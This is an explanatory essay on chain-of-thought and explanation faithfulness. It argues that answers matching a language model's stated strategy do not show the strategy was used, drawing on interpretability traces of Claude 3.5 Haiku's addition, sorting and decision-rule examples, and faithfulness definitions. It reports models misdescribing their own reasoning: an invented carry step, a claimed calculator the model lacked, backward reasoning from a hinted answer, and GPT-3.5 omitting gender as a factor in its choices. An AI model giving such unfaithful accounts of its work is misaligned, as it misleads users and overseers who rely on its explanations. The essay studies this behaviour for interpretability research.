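# Why behavior that matches a stated strategy does not show the strategy was used

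## What is inferred when a model's answers match its stated strategy?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one short piece at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of text rather than writing the rules it follows, and during training it acquires its own methods for tasks such as adding numbers. Nobody has a list of these methods, but people can ask the model how it reached an answer. It will usually describe a clear and sensible procedure, which is its stated strategy. People can then apply that strategy to new questions and check whether the results match the model's answers. They often do. As a two-digit sum illustrates, a match does not show that the model used the strategy, although it is easy to infer that it did.

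### The sum 36+59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It correctly answered 95. When asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3+5+1=9), which is the method schools teach. The researchers also traced the computation that led to 95, and it appears to differ from the method the model described.

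To make the trace, the researchers built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model out of "features", units that each become active for a recognizable property of the text. They then graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. To find out what the arithmetic features respond to, they ran the model on 10,000 short prompts, one for every ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted where each feature was active. On these plots, a feature tied to the rough size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one tied to the last digits appears as a regular grid.

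For 36+59, the graph has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. In this path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The numbers in these labels are approximate because each feature responds to a range.

The other path finds the last digit exactly. A feature that detects a number ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number that ends in 9. This feeds what the researchers call a lookup table feature, which is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. That feature then leads to one for sums ending in 5. The model has in effect memorized the addition table for single digits, as many people have. Combining the two paths gives a sum that is near 92 and ends in 5, and the closest such number is 95.

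The model's explanation is partly right. In both the explanation and the trace, the final 5 comes from 6+9, but they differ on how the model gets the 9 in the tens place. The explanation describes adding 3+5 and a 1 carried from the ones column, whereas in the trace no 1 is carried and the 9 comes from the size estimate.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the 95 in the conversational version and found the same set of features, which suggests that the model adds the same way in conversation as it does when given a bare sum. They suggest that its explanation does not match its method because it learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever internal adjustments made its sums come out right. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account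 of the same work, the model may have had people's written explanations to copy when learning to explain, but no such hints when learning to add.

This evidence comes from one older model, and the researchers say their traces are partial. The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the published cases, which are the successes, the graphs capture a small fraction of the model's computation, so they could miss a carry that the model computed. The researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis, which they test by changing features and watching the output. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, calls the results suggestive, not definitive. In a different model, Dalton found that carry information can be read from the internal states, but that altering it does not reliably change the answer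 in the way carrying predicts. Models also seem to differ in how they add. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in several openly available models. Regardless of the details of any one trace, matching answers are weak evidence that a model used its stated strategy, because more than one procedure adds two-digit numbers correctly and training could have left a model with any of them.

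### Explanations written before and after the answer

The model mentioned carrying only after it had written 95. The order matters because a language model produces each piece of text from the text before it. Reasoning written before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, becomes part of the model's input and can help produce the answer. An explanation written afterward cannot have helped produce it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes such an explanation as a separate computation that runs on text already containing the answer. This second computation is not guaranteed to use the internal state that produced the answer, and it could construct a plausible story from the answer alone.

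The same model can give either kind of explanation, depending on the request. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) collected both kinds for every question it used, one by asking the model to think step by step and the other by asking it to justify the answer it had already given without changing it. If Claude had written its working first, the carried 1 would have been in the text for it to use when it reached the tens digit.

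A model whose answers match its stated strategy may not have used that strategy. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five fairly small models on four sets of two-choice questions. They trained a simple classifier to predict each model's final answer from its internal state just before the reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.9 on most tasks, so the answer was largely settled before the model began reasoning. Replacing the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis changed the answer in no more than 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task.

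Logic problems were the exception. The classifier scored only between 0.69 and 0.88 on them, and the written reasoning also helped, raising the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65.4% to 89.6%. On spotting anachronisms, the same model improved only from 87.4% to 87.8%. This suggests that the models worked out much of the logic as they wrote, and that on the other tasks they mostly wrote up an answer they already had.

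Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar split within Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the trace showed the model taking the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. Given a hint about the final answer, it worked backwards to an intermediate value that would produce the hinted answer.

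A strategy that a model states in its chain of thought may be part of the procedure that produces its answer, but a strategy it states after answering is at best an accurate report of a procedure that has already finished.

### The prediction test

A prediction test can use either kind of explanation. Each item in the test is one question or input that the tester gives the model. The test has four steps.

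1. Elicit the strategy. The tester asks the model how it solves problems of some kind, or how it solved a particular one, and writes down the procedure it gives.
2. Derive the strategy's answers to new items. For 47+38, carrying goes: 7+8=15, write 5, carry 1, then 4+3+1=8. The predicted answer is 85.
3. Run the model on those items. A fresh conversation is best, since an explanation left standing in the text would become input to the next answer.
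4. Score the agreement, as the share of items on which the model's answer equals the predicted one.

The second step is easy for addition because carrying gives an answer to every sum, but many stated strategies are vaguer. If a model explains that it judged a loan risky because the applicant's income was low, a tester may be unable to predict its answer for an applicant with a middling income and large savings. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) represents what a person infers from an explanation as a function *h* from inputs to outputs, with an extra value, ⊥, for "cannot tell". An input *x′* with *h*(*x′*) = ⊥ is "unsimulatable" because the person cannot infer an answer to compare with the model's.

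In published tests, a judge often carries out the second step by reading the explanation and predicting the model's answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a model decides, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease and explains the decision. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it, and the researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer. The test assumes that a faithful explanation, one that is true to how the model decides, should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs.

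Hong and Roth ran a test of this form with human judges as well as models. They gave people 50 starting questions with seven variants of each and explicitly told them to predict what a "robot" would answer, not what they believed to be correct. They needed this distinction because a judge who knows the right answer will predict an accurate model well and may not have used the explanation.

### From matching answers to the procedure

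Suppose the model passes, with full agreement. The reasoning that people then tend to go through, usually without spelling it out, runs as follows.

1. The model states that it uses strategy S.
2. On every item in the test, S yields a definite answer.
3. On every item in the test, the model gave that answer.
4. Therefore S is the procedure that produced the model's answers.

The first three lines can all be true while the fourth is false, because a model can give the answers a strategy would give without using that strategy. Line 4 is about the steps and intermediate results that lead to the outputs described in line 3. For 36+59, those intermediate results could include a carried 1 or an estimate near 92, depending on the method.

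Testing a model on a million items instead of a hundred gives better grounds for expecting its answers to keep matching the stated strategy, but it still doesn't show that the model used that strategy. A different procedure that gives the same answers would get the same perfect score.

The model named S in line 1, but how much that helps show it used S depends on where the statement came from. If Lindsey and colleagues are right about training, Claude 3.5 Haiku would describe carrying whether or not it carried, because the explanations in its training text describe carrying. Its answers match that description for a separate reason: training made its sums correct, and carrying is a correct method. The statement and the answers then agree without either having produced the other.

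Line 4 would follow if we added the premise that, of all the procedures the model might be running, only S gives these answers on these items. For addition that premise is false, because three different procedures give 95. Anthropic lists two that one might have expected before looking inside the model, a huge memorized table of sums and the longhand method taught in school, and the trace revealed a third.

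Mayne and colleagues, who run prediction tests and argue that models' explanations carry useful information, grant that better prediction alone does not confirm that an explanation contains the model's true criteria. Eftekharizadeh makes a similar point about explanations that leave out something known to have changed the answer. The computation behind the explanation may never have drawn on that influence, or it may have done so without the text mentioning it. The transcript looks the same either way, so Eftekharizadeh concludes that "behavioral evidence cannot settle this".

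### All 10,000 sums

The researchers' plots cover all 10,000 sums *a*+*b* in which *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 0 to 99. Carrying, done without slips, gives the correct answer to every one, so the model's answer agrees with carrying exactly when it is correct. If the model gets 9,900 sums right, it agrees with its stated strategy on those 9,900, whatever method it used.

The score in this prediction test is just the model's accuracy at addition, calculated without any information about how the model added. A tester who never read the explanation and predicted each answer with a pocket calculator would get the same score on every item.

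Correct answers to sums that involve carrying count against some procedures, but they don't show that the model carried. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so 4,500 of the 10,000 items involve a carry out of the ones column. A model that added each column and forgot the carry would get the other 5,500 right but be off by ten on all 4,500, answering 85 to 36+59, for example. A single correct answer to such a sum counts against that procedure. But combining the size estimate with the memorized last digit also gives the right answer to 36+59, without a carry.

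## How can two procedures give the same answers on every item?

Carrying and the method that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku both give the right answer to every sum of two numbers below 100, provided they are carried out without error. Logicians distinguish a function's extension from its intension. The extension is the complete set of the function's inputs, each paired with its output. For addition, this set includes (36, 59) paired with 95. The intension is the rule or procedure for getting from an input to its output. Procedures with the same extension can have different intensions.

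Two programs can sort numbers by different procedures and still return the same result for every possible list. Selection sort finds the smallest number in the list, moves it to a new list, and repeats with the numbers that are left. Insertion sort takes the numbers in the order they come and puts each one in its place among those it has already taken. Given 4, 2, 3, 1, both return 1, 2, 3, 4, but after each has placed two numbers, selection sort has 1, 2 and insertion sort has 2, 4. If a list of 1,000 numbers is already in order, selection sort still makes 499,500 comparisons, while insertion sort makes only 999 if it checks each new number against the largest so far. A person who saw only the sorted lists could never tell which program had produced them.

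Two systems are in extensional agreement over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in that set. They have an intensional difference if they use different procedures, whether or not any output differs. The set has to be stated because the systems may disagree on inputs outside it. For example, a stored table of the 10,000 sums from 0+0 to 99+99 gives the same answers to those sums as adding digit by digit with carrying, but it has no entry for 100+1.

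### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark. One teaches English from an old-fashioned grammar that relies on Latin, and the other from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Suppose that the two grammars pick out the same infinite set of English sentences, and that boys from both schools end up sounding alike. Both grammars then "fit" every boy's speech, since both describe it truly, but each "guides" only the boys who learned it, since guiding requires the grammar to be a cause of the speech. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding it.

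Quine added that a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. Noam Chomsky and other linguists disagreed. They thought native speakers unconsciously follow one particular set of rules, even if another set would yield the same sentences. Quine replied that speakers' judgments about which sentences are well formed could not show this, because both sets yield the same sentences. The evidence would have to come from some other disposition, such as a readiness to accept certain transformations of a sentence and not others.

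Quine puzzled over native speakers, whose speech fits a grammar that most of them cannot state. Claude's addition is the reverse case. Claude stated the carrying rule, and its sums fit that rule, but if the trace is right, the rule did not cause them. A prediction test measures whether answers fit a rule, which does not show that the rule produced them, even when the model can state it.

Cognitive scientists later drew similar distinctions. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr separated three levels of explanation for an information-processing system: what it computes and why, what representations and algorithm it uses, and what physical machinery runs them. In his example, a cash register adds at the top level. At the middle level, it might hold numbers as decimal digits, add the last digits first and carry. Most stated strategies describe the middle level, but a prediction test compares answers,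 which belong to the top level. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Full marks on a prediction test are evidence that the model and its stated strategy are weakly equivalent, at least over the items tested, but concluding that the model used the strategy requires strong equivalence.

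A tester may be unable to tell two procedures apart for three reasons. The procedures may give the same output for every possible input, as the sorting programs do. They may agree on every item that a tester could actually pose and score, and differ only on other items. Or they may differ in something the tester does not record, such as the time they take.

### Agreement on every possible input

A rival procedure can match a simple strategy on every item without being too contrived to take seriously. Quine declined to assume otherwise for grammars, partly because mathematicians often find quite different sets of axioms that yield the same theorems. Everyday choices provide an even simpler example.

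Suppose a model has to choose between two apartments using three yes/no cues: whether each apartment is near a station, has a balcony, and allows pets. A yes is always better than a no.

- Strategy A: go through the cues in that order, stop at the first one on which the apartments differ, and choose the apartment with the yes.
- Strategy B: give an apartment 4 points for the station, 2 for the balcony and 1 for pets, add up the points, and choose the apartment with more.

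Strategy A is lexicographic, which means that it ranks apartments by the first cue on which they differ, as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. Strategy B adds up all three cues. Three yes/no cues allow eight different apartments, which make 8×7/2 = 28 pairs, and the two strategies choose the same apartment in all 28.

| First cue that differs | Number of pairs | Closest contest under strategy B |
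|---|---|---|
| Station | 16 | Station only (4) against balcony and pets (3) |
| Balcony | 8 | Balcony only (2) against pets only (1) |
| Pets | 4 | Pets only (1) against nothing (0) |

Let *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ be the differences between the two apartments on the station, balcony and pets cues, each equal to 1, 0 or −1. Strategy B chooses according to whether 4*d*₁+2*d*₂+*d*₃ is positive or negative. The first cue on which the apartments differ always determines that sign. If they differ on the station, the first term is 4 or −4, and the other two terms can offset at most 3 of it. If they tie on the station but differ on the balcony, the balcony term is 2 or −2, and the pets term can offset at most 1 of it. If they differ only on pets, the sum equals *d*₃.

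Each apartment can be written as a row of digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An apartment with a station, no balcony, and pets is 101, which is 5 in binary, and 5 is also its score under strategy B. So strategy B compares the sizes of two binary numbers, while strategy A compares their digits from left to right, just as a person can see that 583 is larger than 579 without reading the last digit.

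The psychologists Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved the general result in 2002, according to Kohli and Jedidi's *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (2007). They showed that adding up weighted yes/no cues ranks options lexicographically if each weight is larger than all the later weights combined. Researchers call such weights noncompensatory because no number of advantages on later cues can make up for a disadvantage on an earlier one. Martignon and Hoffrage's example used the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first three of which are 4, 2 and 1 divided by 8.

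Real data rarely produce weights this lopsided, but the two kinds of strategy still agree most of the time. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek fitted weighted sums to 51 real datasets from fields including ecology and sports. The sums were used to judge which of two objects has more of something unknown, such as which of two houses will bring the higher return. When Şimşek reduced all the cues to two values, an average of only 17% of the fitted sums had noncompensatory weights. Even so, in the median dataset, the first cue that differed gave the same decision as the full sum for 96% of pairs. With the original numerical cues, the figure was 85%. Someone who used one of these strategies and claimed the other would therefore usually match the claim, even on items that weren't chosen to make the strategies agree.

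A model could also use strategy A for some pairs of apartments and strategy B for others, and its choices would still match both strategies on all 28 pairs. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, point out that a large network has room for two separate smaller ones and a mechanism that sends each input to one or the other. They are discussing different tasks, such as language and vision, but a network could divide up a single task in the same way.

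### Agreement on every item a tester could pose

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's contributions are all sensible. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. When the tester types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. When the tester answers, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with all three sentences and types the fourth. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

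The machine therefore gives sensible replies for an hour to whatever the tester types, as Aunt Bertha would. Block concluded that it nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Some philosophers reject this conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence. But whatever intelligence is, finding a stored reply and working one out are different procedures.

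After an hour the stored conversations run out, while Aunt Bertha can carry on. The programmers could prepare a larger table for a longer test, but it would still have a limit. Block replied that people have limits too, since nobody could sit through a test lasting 500 years. The more obvious problem is the table's size. Block assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block needed the machine only to be logically possible, so its size doesn't affect his argument. Size does matter when testing an actual model. A chatbot couldn't have stored every possible conversation, but a table of 10,000 sums would fit easily on a phone.

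Strategies A and B can also agree on every item the tester can pose but disagree on others. Suppose that each apartment cue really has three levels, scored 0, 1 and 2, but the tester's form allows only yes or no, recorded as 1 and 0. The form then can't describe a choice between one apartment that scores 1 for the station and 0 on both other cues, and a second that scores 0 for the station and 2 on both others. Strategy A picks the first because it scores higher for the station. Strategy B picks the second because it gives the first 4 points and the second 2×2+1×2=6.

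Kohli and Jedidi worked out the exact condition for agreement when cues have more than two levels. Each cue's weight times the smallest step between its levels must exceed the most that all later cues could contribute together, which is the sum of each later cue's weight times its full range. With levels 0, 1 and 2, the weights 9, 3 and 1 meet the condition, because 3 is more than 2 and 9 is more than 3×2+1×2=8, but the weights 4, 2 and 1 do not. So whether two strategies agree on every item depends on which inputs one counts as possible.

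Changing the conditions of a test can have the same effect as extending the range of items. *Gears vs Behavior* describes two gearboxes, one with three gears and one with five, that turn a wheel identically when someone turns the crank. Data collected only by cranking by hand don't establish what will happen when someone attaches a motor or flips a switch that nobody has touched before. Block gives a human example in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. Jones's moves are as good as a grandmaster's while both games continue, but if one grandmaster goes home, Jones has nothing to copy.

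In all these examples, something prevents the tester from reaching the items or conditions that would expose the difference, but often the tester just hasn't tried them yet. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) cites an experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several kinds of neural network on a small set of examples that fitted two different rules. One rule depended on the order of the elements and the other on how they nest inside one another. Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, apparently learned the nesting rule, as did one older kind of network. Two other kinds learned the rule about order. New examples revealed this difference, which the training examples could not have shown because they fitted both rules.

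ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychiatrist, also resembled one only in a limited range of exchanges. If a user mentioned a mother, it might answer "Tell me more about your family", because it had a list of replies for that keyword. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, observes that ELIZA and a real psychiatrist may use the same words in reply to a patient. The resemblance usually broke down when a user deliberately tested the program. Nobody had to infer ELIZA's procedure from its replies, because its 200 lines of code were available to read.

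### Differences that the tester does not record

The two sorting programs agree on every list only if the sorted list is all that counts as output. Their running times will usually differ on a long list that is already in order. Timing could also distinguish Block's machine from Aunt Bertha, as McDermott (2013) illustrates in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. She would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that typed every reply at the same speed would not match her. McDermott's remedy is to store a time with each character of every reply, so that the machine pauses where Aunt Bertha would. Recording more than the answers can rule out some rival procedures, but one can always imagine a more elaborate procedure that matches the new records too.

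Psychologists who study human choice do use timing. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* reports on a study of quick choices that compared a weighted sum with take-the-best, a strategy that, like strategy A, goes by the best cue that distinguishes the options. The researchers classified 59% of participants as adding weighted cues and 29% as using take-the-best, then derived predictions about reaction times from each strategy. The same could be done for apartments, since a person who stops at the first difference should be quicker when the apartments differ on the station than when they differ only on pets, while a person who always adds up all three cues has no such reason to be quicker.

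Timing is less informative for a language model that answers in one word, because a standard model runs the same number of layers for an easy word as for a hard one. A tester may instead be able to record the probability the model gave each answer. Under strategy B, an apartment with everything beats one with nothing by 7 points to 0, while an apartment with only a station beats one with a balcony and pets by 4 to 3. If the model gave the winner a much higher probability in the first pair, that would look more like adding points than like stopping at the station, since the station settles both pairs. But neither strategy specifies these probabilities, so the tester would have to assume that a bigger margin in points raises the winner's probability, and would be testing that assumption along with the strategy.

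### What answers can test in a stated strategy

Suppose the model's explanation of its choices is that it looks at the station first and, if the apartments differ there, ignores the balcony and the pets. Part of this explanation is about which inputs change the answer, and part is about the steps the model takes and their order. Ordinary words such as "ignore" and "first" don't distinguish between the two.

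"Ignore" could mean that the balcony makes no difference to the answer. A tester can check that from answers alone by taking pairs that differ on the station, adding or removing balconies, and seeing whether any choice changes. No choice will change under either strategy, even though a model using strategy B looks up the balcony and adds its points every time. So if "ignore" means that the model never considers the balcony in its working, the answers can't confirm it.

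"First" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that the station outranks the other cues, which we can test from the model's answers when a choice sets a station against a balcony and pets. It can also mean that the model processes the station before anything else. A model could add the points for pets first and the points for the station last and still make the same 28 choices.

Answers can also test only part of the explanation of 36+59. If carrying was used, the ones digits should sometimes affect the tens digit of the answer, and they do. Changing 59 to 53 makes the sum 89, so the tens digit is 8 instead of 9. But the answers can't show that a carried 1 produced the change, because that claim is about a step in the procedure.

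Even a claim about how much each cue counts may be more precise than the answers can confirm. The weights 4-2-1, 9-3-1 and 100-10-1 give the same 28 choices, as do infinitely many others. If a model reports that a station is worth exactly four times as much as permission to keep pets, its choices can confirm only that the station outweighs the other two cues together. For much the same reason, Kohli and Jedidi warn against reading the numbers in a lexicographic formula as the value that a consumer places on each feature. Their headline finding is that two-thirds of the people they asked to rate notebook computers "use" some kind of lexicographic rule. The ratings show only that such a rule fits, in Quine's sense, because a person who added up noncompensatory weights would have ranked the computers in the same order.

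Answers can still be evidence against a claim about steps. If adding a balcony reverses a choice between apartments that differ on the station, the model did not apply strategy A correctly to both versions of that pair. Answers can sometimes also reveal something about what is inside. In the gearbox example, *Gears vs Behavior* notes that if the wheel's motion depends only on how the crank is turning now, not on how it turned earlier, the box probably contains no flywheel, or only a very small one. A flywheel would affect the wheel's motion, but having three gears rather than five would not, so turning the crank cannot show which number the box has.

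### How finely to describe the steps

This assumes that we can say when two procedures are the same, which is reasonable to doubt. Described roughly, strategies A and B are the same procedure, since both compare the apartments and let each cue outrank all later ones. Described in more detail, strategy B is several procedures, since a model could add the points left to right or right to left, total each apartment separately, or work with the differences. Described in enough detail, no two runs of a program on different chips are exactly alike.

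Şimşek describes strategy B as adding the differences one cue at a time, starting with the heaviest weight, and keeping a running total. For a station against a balcony and pets, the total goes from 4 to 2 to 1. It stays positive, as it must when the weights are noncompensatory. Seen this way, strategy A is strategy B without the unnecessary additions, and whether that makes it a different procedure depends on whether one cares about the additions.

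Pylyshyn proposed settling on a system's basic operations before comparing algorithms. Two systems are then strongly equivalent if they perform the same basic operations in the same order. This works well for a programming language, because its manual lists the operations. A trained network comes with no such list, so researchers who look inside one have to choose which units to describe it in.

Checking a stated strategy, though, usually doesn't require a complete list of operations, because the explanation names the steps that matter. Claude's explanation of 36+59 mentions a carried 1. It is correct on that point if the model computed a carry and used it to get the tens digit, regardless of which neurons held the carry, and wrong otherwise. An explanation that names fewer steps is easier to get right. For example, "I gave the station priority" is true under either strategy for the apartments,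 while "I stopped after the station" is true only under strategy A.

The tester needs to know what would count as taking the step. Quine raised this problem with a sentence made up of three parts, A, B and C, which one grammar divides into AB and C, and another into A and BC. He argued that asking native speakers which division is real would not help, because linguists had no test for what makes a division real and so did not understand their own question. Asking a model whether it carried is just as unhelpful if the tester doesn't know what carrying would be inside a network. For addition, the tester can at least propose a definite candidate, such as an internal state that is present when the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and that changes the tens digit of the answer when altered.

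McDermott describes a harder case, in which cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind, and a second program converts it into a table like Block's by working out every reply in advance. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimized version of the original program, and that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too. Suppose a tester asks the table for 347+702 and then for its method, and it replies that it added the columns and carried. If the original program added that way, the reply correctly describes how 1,049 got into the table. But the machine answered the tester by looking the number up, which the reply does not describe.

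## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how a model actually reached its answer. They largely agree on this idea but not on how to define it precisely. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that each group of researchers tended to use its own tests, with no consistent formal definition behind them. Several definitions have appeared since, but an explanation that describes the wrong steps can satisfy most of them.

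### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have one without the other. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is plausible but, if the trace is right, unfaithful about the tens digit. A faithful account would describe its two paths, which many people would find an odd way to add.

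Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

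Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Their reason is a little too strong, since Lindsey and colleagues had grounds to judge Claude's explanation after tracing the computation. But someone who only reads an explanation can judge only how convincing it is.

Such readers cannot judge process faithfulness, which is whether an explanation correctly describes the procedure that produced the answer.

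### The Model Assumption

To test for process faithfulness, researchers need some way to tell whether two procedures are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg looked at the tests in use and identified three assumptions behind them. The one that matters most for prediction tests is the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They draw two corollaries from it:

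- **Corollary 1.1:** A method of producing explanations is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions.
- **Corollary 1.2:** An explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from those of the model it explains.

"If and only if" combines two claims. The first is that models with the same process make the same predictions. Corollary 1.2 needs only this claim. For example, if carrying gives 85 for 47+38 and the model answers 75, the model did not carry correctly on that sum. The second is that models with the same predictions use the same process. Concluding from a passed prediction test that the model used its stated strategy requires this second claim, which is false. Strategies A and B choose the same apartment in all 28 pairs, but one stops at the first difference and the other adds up points.

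Corollary 1.1 fails for the same reason. Suppose that two models make identical choices, one using strategy A and the other strategy B, and that some method explains each truthfully. The method gives the models different explanations, so it is unfaithful under the corollary. To satisfy the corollary, it would have to give both models the same explanation. If that explanation described the steps the models take, it would be false of at least one of them.

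The claim that the same process gives the same predictions is safer, but it also needs adjusting for language models, because they can give different outputs to the same input on different runs (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*). A tester can allow for this by comparing how often each answer comes up across runs.

They also reject the other two assumptions for language models. Under the Prediction Assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, yet removing a comma can change a language model's answer. Under the Linearity Assumption, some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Researchers rely on this assumption when they delete the supposedly important words and check whether the answer changes. But a language model may still report a sentiment after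 they have deleted every word expressing one.

Jacovi and Goldberg presented all three assumptions, including the Model Assumption, as implicit in the field's tests and left their merit for later discussion. The apartment example therefore counts against tests that rely on the Model Assumption, not against a theory that they held.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information and will be wrong somewhere. Because researchers can nearly always find a counterexample, Jacovi and Goldberg thought a strictly faithful explanation was a "unicorn" that nobody was likely to find. They asked for a standard for judging when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, but left the formula to others. The degree of faithfulness might vary by task, so a method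 could be good enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. It might also vary across inputs, even from one input to the next.

Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is partly correct, so it seems natural to grade it. But the share of sums on which a model gets the same answer as carrying would measure its answers, not its explanation. A model that looked up every sum in a memorized table could score 99% even if every step in its explanation was wrong.

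### Matching outputs or matching internal states

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal mechanisms.

Their definition of explanatory faithfulness uses a network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from its input and passes on. Let **x**ᵢ be the model's activations at layer *i*, and let **s**ᵢ be what those activations should be according to the explanation. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that **s**ᵢ closely matches **x**ᵢ at every layer. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

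An explanation in ordinary words doesn't specify any activations, so someone first has to work out what a carried 1 would be inside a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three criteria, adapted from work by Jacqueline Harding, for when activations represent something. For a carried 1, they would come to this:

- **Information:** the activations indicate whether the ones digits add up to 10 or more.
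- **Use:** removing that information makes the model worse at finding the tens digit.
- **Misrepresentation:** copying the activations from a sum with a carry into one without makes the model more likely to act as if there were a carry, for example by answering 75 to 32+33.

Carry information could be read from Dalton's model, but altering it did not reliably change the answer the way it would if the model were carrying. The model therefore meets the first criterion but does not clearly meet the other two.

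The main attraction of this definition is that it addresses the steps directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend it with the argument from philosophy of science that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. Likewise, if an explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations meet the three criteria, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were wrong about the mechanism. As with predicting answers, success is evidence only against rival explanations that predict something different. But a rival now has to predict the activations at every layer as well as the final answer, which is much harder.

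The definition has practical drawbacks. A tester needs access to the model's internal states, which companies often don't provide. Someone also has to decide how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this depends on the purpose, because a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires more precision than a rough adjustment. Their account also covers a single network rather than the larger system around it. A chain of thought takes many runs of the network, so a match within one run would cover only part of the procedure.

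### Naming what influenced the answer

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) define faithfulness for people who can see only a model's inputs and outputs. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

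Their definition compares two numbers for each concept in a question, such as the candidates' genders. The causal effect measures how much the model's answers shift when the concept changes and everything else stays the same:

CE(*x*, *C*) = (1/*n*) Σ D( P(*Y* | *x′*) ‖ P(*Y* | *x*) )

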